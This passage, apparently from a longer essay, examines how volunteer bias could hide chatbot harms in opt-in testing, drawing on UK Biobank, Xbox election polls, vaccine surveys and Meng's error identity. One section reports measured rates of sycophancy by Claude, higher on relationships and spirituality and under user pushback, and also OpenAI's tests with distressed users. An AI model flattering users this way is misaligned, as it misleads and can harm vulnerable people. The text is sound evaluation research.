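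404 Media reports on a longer study, in which researchers surveyed more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year. People who used chatbots more were lonelier later, and lonelier people used chatbots more later. Both effects were small and about the same size. A third factor could explain both, but if loneliness and chatbot use do increase each other, the small effects could build up over time, and a four-week trial might capture only the start.

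Phang and colleagues think 28 days may be too short. They also expect that assigning topics and voices reduced emotional use, because people usually confide in a chatbot by choice. An opt-in test without set tasks would avoid this problem, but it would still rely on people to report their own state of mind accurately.

Such a test could also attract too many emotionally dependent users. Fang and colleagues found more emotional dependence and problematic use among participants who trusted the chatbot more and felt more socially attracted to it. Trust and attraction are also plausible reasons to want the next version early, and a cohort with too many such people would make dependence look more common than it is.

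### Finding the heaviest users

The separate analysis covered ordinary use, with no assigned tasks. OpenAI ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to look for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. No employee read the conversations. The company compared a random sample of Advanced Voice Mode users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages on at least one day.

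Emotional use was rare even among the power users. Most showed a given emotional cue in less than 1% of their conversations, if at all. The cue appeared regularly in the top tenth, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) concludes that effects on such a small group may not be noticeable in platform-wide averages.

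OpenAI followed about 6,000 power users for up to three months. Emotional cues stayed level or declined for most of those with enough days of use to show a trend, but increased for a small minority. The company couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else in their lives had caused the increase, because it knew too little about them. Volunteers have an advantage here because a company can ask them what else was happening in their lives.

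OpenAI did ask users, through a pop-up survey that drew 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. People still had to volunteer, though only to answer eleven multiple-choice questions, and Phang and colleagues warn of selection bias. The pop-up appeared only on the website, although voice mode had at first been available only on phones. After the researchers restricted the analysis to people who mostly wrote in English, they could match survey answers to conversations for only about 400 users. Those who called ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional cues in their conversations, so the answers were at least informative.

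OpenAI also believes that users should be informed of any experiment on emotional wellbeing and opt in to it. This is reasonable, but it means that such experiments will always rely on volunteers, and that a company can't avoid volunteer bias by running an A/B test without telling users. The company can still choose whom to invite, and it can identify heavy users from usage records without anyone having to declare a diagnosis. If the 0.15% group were ten times as common among the people invited, a cohort of 10,000 would contain about 30 of them instead of 3, even if they still joined at a fifth of the usual rate. If no harm were observed among those 30, the upper limit on the true rate of harm would be just under 10%, compared with 63% for a group of 3.

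### Sycophancy depends on the subject

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives the best available figures on how much sycophancy varies by conversation topic. Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept those from about 639,000 unique users. In roughly 38,000 of the remaining conversations, or 6%, people wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. An automated grader judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position under pressure, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

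Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships were the subject of 12% of the requests for guidance and, by these figures, about a third of the sycophantic conversations. Anthropic notes that the grader may have misclassified some conversations and that Claude's users don't represent the general population. Grading errors probably don't explain such large differences between subjects, unless the grader was much worse at judging some subjects than others.

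These rates make the behaviour fairly easy to find. If 10,000 testers each had one conversation typical of Claude's users, about 600 would ask for personal guidance, and about 70 of those would ask about a relationship. Claude would be sycophantic in around 18 of the 70. If the testers were mostly programmers and brought up relationships a tenth as often, there would be only about 2 sycophantic conversations about relationships, which the company could easily miss.

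Harm to vulnerable people remains much harder to find, because a vulnerable person has to raise the relevant subject. A representative cohort of 10,000 would include 15 people with heightened attachment. If each had one conversation a day for 28 days, and they asked for relationship advice only as often as everyone else, they would have about 3 conversations of that kind between them, and the model would probably be sycophantic in one or none. The 3 such people in the volunteer cohort would have fewer than one conversation of that kind between them. But people with heightened attachment may well talk about relationships more than others do, at least when no company is watching.

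What a cohort reveals also depends on how its testers talk to the model. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of those without pushback. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, more than on any other subject. A tester who accepts the first answer is therefore less likely to see sycophancy than a user who keeps insisting that her husband is entirely to blame.

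Anthropic has tested newer models on conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, so those users didn't have to be present, or still vulnerable, at the time of the test. Earlier models had been sycophantic in these conversations, and the newer models had to continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. This is a hard test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.

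OpenAI likewise tests its models on deliberately difficult conversations, because distress is rare in ordinary traffic. In its tests involving possible delusions, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 93% for the October version. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly, so the 27% does not mean that most distressed users received a bad reply in August. OpenAI also found that clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time when judging responses to conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, so there is some doubt about what counts as a good reply.

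## Who volunteers: UK Biobank and studies of research subjects

The cohort sizes above are based on a guess that vulnerable users might join at a fifth of the usual rate. Medical researchers have measured such rates for other kinds of volunteering. One of the best-documented cases is UK Biobank, a long-term health study of about 500,000 people in Britain. Its organisers kept some information about everyone they invited, so researchers can compare those who joined with those who didn't.

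### Half a million volunteers

Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank posted invitations to 9,238,453 people aged 40 to 69 who lived within about 25 miles of one of its 22 assessment centres, and 503,317 (5.45%) joined. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) reports that 8.3% of people in the least deprived areas took part, against 3.1% in the most deprived. People aged 60 or over were about three times as likely to join as those in their early forties.

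The volunteers were also healthier than other people of their age. Among men aged 45 to 54, 15% smoked, compared with 22% in a national survey, and 4.6% reported cardiovascular disease, compared with 10.9%. Death rates, which don't depend on questionnaire answers, were also lower. At ages 70 to 74, they were 46.2% below the national rate for men and 55.5% below it for women. Part of that gap may close as the volunteers age, since people who are already dying are unlikely to travel to an assessment centre.

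Epidemiologists call this the healthy volunteer effect, but it doesn't hold for every habit. Although relatively few volunteers smoked, the younger smokers who joined smoked more than usual. Among the men in this group, 46% smoked at least 20 cigarettes a day, compared with 41% nationally. A cohort can therefore have too few people with a risky habit and still include some of the most extreme cases.

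### People with psychiatric illness

In 2016 UK Biobank began emailing its members a questionnaire about their mental health. *Mental health in UK Biobank* reports that 339,092 people received the email and 157,366, or 31% of the whole cohort, had completed the questionnaire by July 2017. In *Factors associated with sharing e-mail information and mental health survey participation*, Adams, Hill and colleagues (2019) used medical records to examine who had not completed it. After they adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, members with a diagnosed mental disorder had 0.68 times the odds of completing it compared with other members. If 31% of other members completed it, about 23% of those with a diagnosis did. Education was far more strongly associated with completion, as members with a degree had 4.43 times the odds of those with no qualifications.

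All these people had already joined UK Biobank, so the questionnaire was a second filter. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence about the first. In the population that UK Biobank invited, 9.3% of people described their health as poor, but only 4.4% of the volunteers did, so people in poor health joined at about half the average rate. If mental illness has the same effect on joining, people with a diagnosis would pass both filters at a little over a third of the usual rate. A chatbot cohort of 10,000 selected in the same way would contain about 5 of the 15 people with heightened emotional attachment, instead of the 3 in the earlier table. This is only a rough guide, because poor health is not the same as a crisis, and someone in a manic episode may behave quite differently from someone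 with a diagnosis on file.

People who merely have a disposition to psychiatric illness seem to take part in studies almost as often as everyone else. In *Association of Genetic Risk for Schizophrenia With Nonparticipation Over Time*, Martin, Tilling and colleagues (2016) studied 7,867 children in the Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children, a long-running British study of families. They scored each child by adding up the effects of thousands of common genetic variants that each slightly change the risk of schizophrenia. For each standard deviation increase in the score, the odds of missing a clinic visit were 14% to 16% higher, and the odds of missing a questionnaire were 7% to 15% higher. The pattern was consistent from age 1 to 15, before schizophrenia usually begins.

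These effects are small. A child whose score was higher than about 98% of other children's would have roughly 1.3 times the average child's odds of missing a visit, and the score explained less than 0.5% of the variation in who took part. If people prone to delusional thinking behave similarly, an estimate of a fifth of the usual rate is much too pessimistic for them, and an opt-in cohort might include nearly as many of them as a random sample would. The people missing from the cohort would then mostly be those who are already ill.

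Analysts often fill in missing answers by looking at similar people who did reply. Martin and colleagues also point out that this can fail if the illness itself makes people stop replying, because those who keep replying are then the ones who stayed well. Recruiting more people wouldn't solve this problem. A tester who gradually stops sleeping and then stops filling in the daily survey would look to the analyst like someone who lost interest.

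Two findings don't fit the pattern of healthier people volunteering. Adams and colleagues found that members with a family history of severe depression were slightly more likely to complete the mental health questionnaire (1.11 times the odds), perhaps because they cared about the subject. *Comparison of risk factor associations in UK Biobank* (Batty, Gale and colleagues, 2020) found a higher suicide rate in UK Biobank than in health surveys with much better response rates, although the volunteers had lower death rates from heart disease and cancer. The comparison is uncertain because there were few suicides, but a cohort that is unusually healthy on average can evidently still include people in serious trouble.

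### Whether the associations survive

Fry and colleagues accept that UK Biobank is unsuitable for measuring how common a disease is. They argue that it can still show how an exposure such as smoking relates to a disease, as long as it includes enough people with different levels of exposure. If smoking doubles everybody's risk of a heart attack, it will double the risk among volunteers too, even if few of them smoke. By the same argument, an opt-in cohort might underestimate how many users a flattering chatbot harms but correctly show how much the flattery multiplies users' risk of harm.

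Batty and colleagues tested the argument by comparing UK Biobank with 18 English and Scottish health surveys that had an average response rate of 68%. People who had ever smoked died of cardiovascular disease at 2.04 times the rate of those who never had in UK Biobank, and at 1.99 times the rate in the surveys. Most other associations agreed nearly as well, but the link between smoking and lung cancer was weaker in UK Biobank.

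Keyes and Westreich (2019), in *UK Biobank, big data, and the consequences of non-representativeness*, disputed the claim that a study can find valid associations without representative participants. Volunteering can distort an association when the effect differs between people and the volunteers are mostly of one kind. If flattery harms only people in crisis and none of them join, the cohort will show no effect.

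The other arises when the exposure and the outcome both influence who joins. In an invented example, half of 100,000 chatbot users are heavy users, and 10% of each half are in distress, so heavy use and distress are unrelated. Heavy users are keen to take part, and 4% of them volunteer whether or not they are distressed. Light users volunteer at a rate of 1% if they are well and 0.2% if they are distressed.

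| | Distressed volunteers | Other volunteers | Share distressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |
| Light users | 10 | 450 | about 2% |

Among the volunteers, heavy users are more than four times as likely to be distressed as other volunteers, and a company could conclude that its product was causing their distress. Random assignment prevents this mistake at the start of a test, because chance decides which version each volunteer gets. But it doesn't help detect the harm flattery does if the people it harms never volunteered.

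Volunteering has created an association between genetic variants and sex in some studies. Outside the sex chromosomes, men and women carry the same variants equally often, so those variants shouldn't predict sex. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* describes evidence that they appear to do so in UK Biobank and among customers of the testing company 23andMe, both of which people actively join, but not in studies that enrol people more passively. This happens because some variants affect willingness to take part differently in men and women.

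Van Alten and colleagues tested whether volunteering had distorted associations in UK Biobank by comparing 21 of them with the 2011 census, which had a 95% response rate. They restricted the census data to people whom UK Biobank could have invited. All 21 associations differed, and a few had the wrong sign in UK Biobank. For example, volunteers born before 1950 were slightly less likely than younger ones to report poor health, whereas in the census the older group was more likely to.

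This conflicts with Batty and colleagues' result less than it seems to. They studied causes of death, while the census comparison covered employment, education, housing and self-rated health, which themselves affect who volunteers. Van Alten and colleagues add that surveys with a 68% response rate may share some of UK Biobank's bias, which would make UK Biobank's agreement with them less reassuring.

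### Before and after weighting

To correct the bias, van Alten and colleagues estimated each volunteer's probability of joining from characteristics the census also recorded, such as age, education, region and number of cars. They weighted each volunteer by the inverse of that probability, so someone with a 2% chance of joining counts five times as much as someone with a 10% chance. Weighting raised the share of volunteers in poor health from 4.4% to 8.5%, close to the true 9.3%.

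Before weighting, volunteers who did no physical activity died at 1.34 times the rate of those who did more than 7.5 hours a week. Weighting raised that ratio to 2.03, but it changed the associations between other habits and death only slightly. A plausible reason for the increase is that inactive people who came to an assessment centre were healthier than most inactive people. The census doesn't record exercise or later deaths, so it can't be used to confirm the weighted ratio.

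Where the census did allow a check, weighting removed an average of 87% of the bias in associations between yes-or-no characteristics. This fell to about 69% when the researchers left the two characteristics being compared out of the weighting model. The lower figure is more relevant to a chatbot company, because no census counts people who are manic or attached to a chatbot. Even 69% may be optimistic, since reaching it would require other characteristics to predict mania as accurately as education and housing predict each other.

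Volunteer bias appears to distort findings on social and behavioural traits most. In *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses*, Schoeler, Speed and colleagues (2023) weighted the volunteers on 14 characteristics and recalculated how far the genetic influences on pairs of traits overlap. The genetic correlation of risk-taking with insomnia rose from 0.02 to 0.31, and with depression or anxiety from 0.27 to 0.47. Most pairs changed much less, and only 5 of the 153 changed by a statistically significant amount. Still, loneliness and reliance on a chatbot are more like risk-taking than lung cancer, so the good agreement on causes of death is a weak reason to trust a cohort of chatbot testers.

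Weighting also costs precision. Schoeler and colleagues give a simple formula for the effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be as precise. If the weights *w* average 1 across *n* people, it is

*n* / (1 + variance of *w*).

If all the weights are equal, their variance is zero and weighting doesn't reduce the effective sample size. Schoeler and colleagues' weights ranged from 0.02 to 50, so a few volunteers each counted as 50 people. Van Alten and colleagues calculated that weighting reduced UK Biobank's effective sample size from 491,268 usable volunteers to about 157,000, or 32% of the original number.

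The effective sample size can mislead when the underrepresented group is tiny. In the earlier cohort of 10,000, the 3 volunteers with heightened attachment would each have a weight of 5 and everyone else a weight just under 1. The variance of the weights is about 0.005, so the effective sample size is about 9,950, which looks excellent even though the company has observed only 3 members of the group.

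### The wording of an advertisement

UK Biobank attracted healthy people, but studies that ask for something else can attract different people. Rosnow and Rosenthal (1997), in *People studying people*, review several decades of research, mostly in psychology, on who volunteers for studies. They are most confident that volunteers tend to be better educated, of higher social class, more intelligent, more sociable and more in need of approval. The link with education appeared in 24 of 26 studies.

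The evidence on mental health is much more divided. Of 34 studies, 15 found volunteers significantly more maladjusted than other people, and about 9 found the opposite. Rosnow and Rosenthal attribute part of this disagreement to what people were volunteering for, since maladjusted people were especially likely to volunteer for unusual situations, such as drug research and hypnosis. Rosnow and Rosenthal's method counts studies without considering how large each difference was, so it indicates the direction of these tendencies better than their size.

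People with a strong need for approval are easier to persuade, and Rosnow and Rosenthal conclude that an experiment using only volunteers would exaggerate the power of propaganda. Volunteers might likewise be more pleased by a flattering chatbot than most users are. In studies, volunteers also tended to go along with what they thought the experimenter expected, so if a company asks whether its new model seems too flattering, some testers will probably say yes because the question suggests it.

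People also volunteer more readily when they are interested in the topic. Rosnow and Rosenthal reproduce an old survey of 3,116 fruit growers in which the true answers were known. The 10% who replied to the first mailing owned an average of 456 trees, compared with 329 for all growers. After two more mailings, the respondents' average had fallen to 385. If chatbot users respond in the same way, a sign-up page that fills within a day will attract the heaviest users, and keeping it open and sending reminders will bring the sample somewhat closer to the average.

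Two American psychologists, Carnahan and McFarland, isolated the effect of an invitation's wording on who volunteers. In the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, students who played guards in a mock prison soon began to abuse those who played prisoners, and many textbooks cite it as proof that a bad situation can corrupt ordinary people. In *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, published in 2007 as *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment*, Carnahan and McFarland asked whether ordinary people would have applied. They advertised in university newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee, offering male students $70 a day. Some advertisements invited them to "a psychological study of prison life", as the original had, and the others omitted "of prison life".

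After screening, the prison study had 30 male applicants and the plain one had 61. The prison applicants scored higher on aggression, authoritarianism, manipulativeness, narcissism and the wish for some groups to dominate others, and lower on empathy and altruism. The gaps ranged from a quarter of a point on a five-point scale for empathy to about two-thirds of a point for aggression. When Carnahan and McFarland asked other students to answer as if they were applying, the two wordings made no difference to their answers, so the real applicants were probably not just presenting themselves as suitable for a prison.

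Three extra words were therefore enough to change who applied, though the two groups overlapped in personality. When a statistical model used personality scores to predict which advertisement each man had answered, it was right for 57 of the 61 plain applicants but only 16 of the 30 prison applicants. The money presumably attracted many of the other 14. Carnahan and McFarland didn't run a mock prison, so their study doesn't show how their applicants would have behaved in one. Haney and Zimbardo, who had run the original experiment, criticised the study in 2009. McFarland and Carnahan (2009) replied in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants* that the original takes too little account of self-selection. That dispute is about what happened at Stanford and doesn't affect the finding that the two groups of applicants differed.

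### Who would answer an invitation to test a chatbot

None of these researchers studied chatbot testers, so this is an inference. An invitation to "try our most capable model early and tell us what you think" would probably attract educated, confident people with an interest in technology. People who are unwell would be under-represented, though perhaps by a factor of two or three rather than five. An invitation to "meet a warmer ChatGPT that remembers you" could well attract lonely people and those already attached to the chatbot, and these testers might be more vulnerable than the average user. A request for help with research on emotional wellbeing might attract many people with depression in the family.

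There is much less direct evidence about who joins software tests. The forum posts and feature trials described earlier fit the first kind of invitation, but they contain no information about the testers' mental health.

UK Biobank knew only the age, sex, neighbourhood deprivation and location of most people who ignored its invitation letter, whereas a chatbot company already has usage records for everyone it invites. The company could fairly easily check whether people who accept talk to the chatbot at night, or about their marriages, as often as people who decline. It could also send two differently worded invitations to random halves of its users and see who answers each. Analysing the conversations of people who declined would raise a privacy problem, but the company could limit the comparison to group totals.

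Repeating the invitation wouldn't necessarily bring in new people. Rosnow and Rosenthal found that volunteering is fairly stable: when researchers asked people twice to do the same task, the median correlation between their decisions was 0.80. A company that runs an opt-in phase before every release may therefore hear from much the same testers each time, who will get better at testing and probably become less like other users.

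### Recruiting vulnerable people on purpose

If too few vulnerable people volunteer, a company could seek them out. Fry and colleagues recommend this approach for studying how disease risk varies with ethnicity. They would recruit many people from each ethnic group instead of a representative, mostly white sample. Deliberate recruitment would reduce the number of testers needed for the comparison of two chatbot versions described earlier from about 575,000 to about 860.

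Van Alten and colleagues support oversampling of this kind if the recruits are representative of their own group and the researchers supply weights that restore each group to its true share. The first condition is hard to meet. A psychiatric clinic could help a company find people with a history of psychosis, but they would be in treatment and well enough to agree. People who have not yet had a first episode would not be on any clinic's list.

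The ethical objection is that the company would be exposing people to something because it suspects it might harm them. Rosnow and Rosenthal describe researchers' basic duty as doing no physical or psychological harm to participants while producing valid results, and here these two aims conflict. They also quote the psychologist John Darley, who held that participants have some rights that no benefit to others can outweigh. Consent is also a problem, because a person in a manic episode may agree to anything.

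Researchers often deal with such risks by excluding vulnerable people. Carnahan and McFarland turned away 48 applicants, about a third of the total, for reasons that included mental health problems in themselves or their families. That was sensible for a study that advertised a mock prison, but a chatbot company that did the same would protect its testers and then release the model to the people it had excluded, without having tested it with them.

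The best reply to the objection is that vulnerable people already use chatbots, and if nobody tests a new version with them, they will meet it on release day with no one monitoring them. Some safeguards would make a test less dangerous than an unmonitored release. The company could enrol people who are currently well and already use the chatbot, and give them only a version that clinicians have reviewed and expect to be no worse than the current one. It could pay a clinician to check on them regularly, who could move anyone back to the old version. It could also agree in advance to stop at the first signs of trouble, such as lost sleep or a belief becoming firmer, instead of waiting for a hospital admission. These precautions would exclude people in crisis, for whom testing on past or invented conversations seems the only defensible method.

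The safeguards might also hide the harm. Rosnow and Rosenthal describe an experiment by Gerald Gardner on unpredictable noise, which earlier studies had found made people perform worse on tasks. Gardner got the same result until new US rules required him to use a consent form. He then tested people with and without the form and found that the effect disappeared in those who had signed it, apparently because being told they could leave at any time gave them a sense of control.

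In another of their examples, which is even closer to flattery, Jerome Resnick and Thomas Schwartz had an experimenter say "Good" or "OK" whenever participants began a sentence with "I" or "we". Participants who didn't know the purpose began more and more sentences that way, while those who had learned about the procedure beforehand did so less and less. One of the informed participants explained that he had wanted to "play it cool".

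Vulnerable testers who have read that a chatbot may flatter them, and that they can stop whenever they like, have some protection against the flattery. The company still has to tell them both things, but if it estimates the harm from these testers, its estimate will probably be too low for users who get the same model after release without a warning.

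## Two very large volunteer samples: Xbox polls and vaccine surveys

A company that can't recruit a representative cohort might still correct its results, as researchers did by reweighting UK Biobank. Surveys are a good way to test such corrections because the true answer sometimes becomes public later. In 2012, researchers used a poll of video-game players to estimate candidates' support in the US presidential election and came very close to the result. In 2021, a survey with about 250,000 responses a week badly overestimated how many Americans had received a COVID-19 vaccine, even after weighting.

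### A poll of video-game players

Wang, Rothschild and colleagues ran a short poll on the Xbox gaming platform during the last 45 days of the race between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney (*Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*). Players could answer once a day, and the poll always asked how they would vote. Nobody received an invitation, so players had to find the poll on the Xbox Live home page each day (Gelman, Goel and colleagues, *High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative Data*). The researchers collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people.

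The Xbox respondents were very unlike American voters. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and for people aged 18 to 29 the figures were 65% and 19%. The unadjusted answers pointed to a landslide for Romney, who lost. The magazine *Literary Digest* made a similar mistake in 1936, when it used more than two million postal replies to predict that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won every state except Maine and Vermont.

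### Multilevel regression and poststratification

Wang and colleagues corrected their sample in three steps:

1. They divided the electorate into cells, each containing people with the same combination of traits, such as women over 65 with a degree.
2. They estimated support for Obama in each cell.
3. They averaged these estimates, counting each cell in proportion to its share of the electorate and ignoring its share of the sample.

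The last step is poststratification. If cell *j* contains *N*ⱼ voters and the estimated support in it is *y*ⱼ, the estimate for the whole electorate is

Σ *N*ⱼ*y*ⱼ / Σ *N*ⱼ.

The table shows the calculation for an invented poll of 1,000 players with only four cells.

| Cell | Players polled | Support in the poll | Support after regression | Share of electorate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
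| Men under 30 | 800 | 40% | 40% | 10% | 4.0 |
| Women under 30 | 50 | 60% | 61% | 10% | 6.1 |
| Men 30 and over | 140 | 45% | 45% | 40% | 18.0 |
| Women 30 and over | 10 | 70% | 66% | 40% | 26.4 |

In the raw poll, 420 of the 1,000 players (42%) support the candidate. The corrected estimate, which is the sum of the last column, is 54.5%, so the predicted result changes from a heavy defeat to a comfortable win.

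The second step uses a regression because cells like the last one are too small to be reliable on their own. That cell has only ten women, who represent 40% of the electorate. The regression uses the whole sample to estimate how support varies with sex and with age, then combines the two. Younger women are 20 points more favourable than younger men, and older men are 5 points more favourable than younger men, so older women should be at about 65%. The ten women's own answers raise that estimate only slightly, to 66%.

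Wang and colleagues divided players into cells by eight traits: sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in 2008. There were 176,256 cells, with an average of about two players in each over the 45 days, and the skew towards young men must have left a great many empty. The regression was "multilevel", meaning it pulled the estimates for groups with few players, such as small states, towards the average for groups of the same kind. The researchers estimated each cell's share of the electorate from interviews with 101,638 people leaving polling stations in 2008.

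On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's support differed from the result by 0.6 percentage points. The median error across the 50 states and the District of Columbia was 1.8 points. An Xbox poll reaches very few women aged 65 and over, yet the estimate for them was 49.5%, against 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll. The estimates for some groups were less accurate, and the one for white moderates was 7 points too high.

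The researchers published this analysis after the election, when they already knew who had won. They used population data only from 2008 to show that the method could have worked in real time, but they could still have settled on a model that happened to fit. The state and subgroup results are more convincing than the national figure because a model would be unlikely to match all of them by luck.

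### A swing that mostly didn't happen

The results depended heavily on which traits the researchers adjusted for. After the first presidential debate, on 3 October, Obama went from leading the polls by about 4 points to trailing by about 1, and commentators concluded that he had lost voters. Gelman, Goel and colleagues tested this in *The Mythical Swing Voter* with 83,283 Xbox players who had first answered before the debate. They found the same sharp fall in Obama's support when they adjusted for sex, race, age, education and state, but most of it disappeared when they also adjusted for party, ideology and past vote.

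Democrats had become less willing to answer. Among white male graduates aged 30 to 44 in California, for example, Republicans made up a larger share of participants after the debate than before. Weighting by demographic traits can't correct this, because these men all belong to the same demographic cell. Telephone polls also show signs of a shift in who responds. Between two surveys by the Pew Research Center, Obama's support fell from 51% to 46%, while the share of people who remembered voting for him in 2008 fell from 47% to 42%. The second drop is more likely to have come from different people answering the phone than from people misremembering their vote.

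### Three surveys of vaccination

In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three surveys with the official count of American adults who had received a first dose. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled that count from state and local records.

| Survey | Approximate size | Recruitment | Traits used in weighting | Overestimate in May 2021 |
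|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to a random sample of Facebook users | Age, gender, state and some unspecified traits | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Texts and emails to randomly chosen households | Age, sex, race, education, state and household size | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | A standing panel, recruited by post from random addresses | Age, gender, race, education, income, location and, in most waves, party | 4.2 points |

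Delphi-Facebook was less of a volunteer sample than the Xbox poll, because Facebook chose whom to invite. But typically only about 2% of people respond to such invitations on Facebook, so those who answered had largely selected themselves. The official count may be slightly wrong. If it was off by 5% in either direction, Delphi-Facebook's error was between 14 and 20 points.

Delphi-Facebook didn't weight by education or race. People without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and their share of the weighted sample was nearly 20 points too low. That can't be the whole explanation, because Household Pulse weighted by both and still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship contributed, since it is related to both vaccination and answering surveys. Whatever the missing trait was, vaccinated people were more willing to answer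 than apparently similar unvaccinated people.

Axios-Ipsos took political party into account in 6 of its 11 waves, but Bradley and colleagues attribute its accuracy mainly to how it recruited people. Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panel members who lacked them. The survey's sample resembled the population before any weighting, so it needed little correction.

Random recruitment doesn't guarantee accuracy, however. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, examined the Indian version of the Facebook survey alongside a telephone survey of randomly selected people. On average, the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by 37 percentage points and the telephone survey by 14, even though the telephone survey's response rate (55%) was slightly higher than that of Axios-Ipsos (50%). In Germany, *Evaluating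 the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 surveys differed significantly from the official vaccination rate, with a median error of 9.8 points.

### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng, one of Bradley's co-authors, had worked out in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) exactly how an error like this depends on who takes part. Suppose a population has *N* people, of whom *n* are in the sample. Let *Y* be each person's outcome, such as 1 for vaccinated and 0 for unvaccinated. Let *R* be 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else, and let *f* = *n*/*N* be the fraction of the population in the sample.

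The sample average is the average of *R* × *Y* over the whole population, divided by the average of *R*, which is *f*. Subtracting the true average of *Y* gives the error:

error = (average of *RY* − *f* × average of *Y*) / *f*.

The expression in brackets is the covariance of *R* and *Y*. A covariance is the correlation between two quantities, ρ, multiplied by both their standard deviations. Since *R* is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Writing σ for the standard deviation of *Y* and dividing by *f*, we get

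error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ = ρ × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × σ.

The error is the product of three terms: the correlation between taking part and the outcome, a term that shrinks as the sample covers more of the population, and how much the outcome varies between people. This is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any sample as long as people's answers are accurate.

A simple random sample of *m* people has a typical squared error of about σ²/*m*. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's error gives the effective sample size of a biased sample:

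*m* ≈ *n* / ((*N* − *n*) × ρ²).

Meng's main example is the 2016 US election, in which people who intended to vote for Donald Trump were slightly less likely to report it in a large survey. He estimated the correlation at about −0.005. Suppose that 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, had answered such a survey. Then *n*/(*N* − *n*) is 1/99, and the effective sample size is

1 / (99 × 0.005²) ≈ 404.

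A random sample of about 400 people would have been just as accurate as the huge survey. The survey's tiny margin of error would also have made people too confident in its wrong answer, a problem that Meng says gets worse with more data.

When the true answer is known, the effective sample size is (σ/error)², where σ is the population standard deviation. For Delphi-Facebook in May 2021, σ was about 0.49 and the error was 0.17, so the weekly sample of 250,000 was about as accurate as a random sample of 8 people. Bradley and colleagues likewise estimated an effective sample size below 10 for April.

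The same thing could easily happen to a chatbot cohort. Suppose that 60% of 800 million users would like a new model, but 65% of 10,000 volunteers do. The effective sample size is (0.49/0.05)², or about 96. By Meng's formula, the correlation between volunteering and liking the model is only 0.00036, mainly because the cohort is such a small fraction of all users. People who would like the model were still about 1.24 times as likely to volunteer as people who wouldn't, and for product enthusiasts that ratio could well be higher.

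The effective sample size in the UK Biobank studies would not reveal this problem because, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out, it does not account for bias that remains after weighting. A sample of 10,000 equally weighted volunteers would have an effective sample size of 10,000 even if bias remained.

### Why one correction worked

Poststratification works if people who take part have the same outcomes, on average, as people in the same cell who don't. In Meng's terms, the correlation between taking part and the outcome must be close to zero within each cell. Wang and colleagues asked players about party, ideology and past vote, which predict how Americans vote so well that it mattered little which Democrats or Republicans had an Xbox. The vaccine surveys had mostly demographic data, and adjusting for it left a strong link between being vaccinated and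 answering.

Pollsters had also spent decades learning what predicts a vote. In early 2021 nobody had comparable experience predicting who would get a COVID-19 vaccine, so even careful survey designers would have had trouble choosing the right traits.

Researchers could check the Xbox polls against the election result and the vaccine surveys against the CDC's count. They could not have judged the accuracy of their results from the samples alone, because the samples included only people who took part and so contained no direct information about how those people differ from everyone else. Without the CDC's count, Delphi-Facebook and Household Pulse would have looked like two large surveys that supported each other.

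No agency counts the people whom chatbots have harmed, so a company that reweights its volunteers has no such check on its estimate of harm. After each release, it may be able to compare the cohort's ratings and usage with those of all users. Meng suggests using errors from earlier, similar studies to judge how large the next study's error might be, which seems sensible here because much the same people tend to volunteer each time. But even if the company learned how much its volunteers differ from other users in how well they like a model, it would still have to guess how much they differ in their risk of harm.

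### What a chatbot company knows about its testers

A chatbot company can use its usage records to count its users in each cell, based on traits such as hours of use, time of night and subject of conversation. Weighting by these traits would correct a cohort with too many programmers and too few people who ask about their marriages.

The company usually doesn't know which users sleep badly, live alone, have just lost a husband or are prone to delusional thinking. It could ask testers when they sign up, but poststratification also requires the number of such people among all users. To estimate that number, the company would have to survey a random sample of users, and lonely or distressed people might not answer. If they didn't, the survey would have the same selection bias as the tester cohort.

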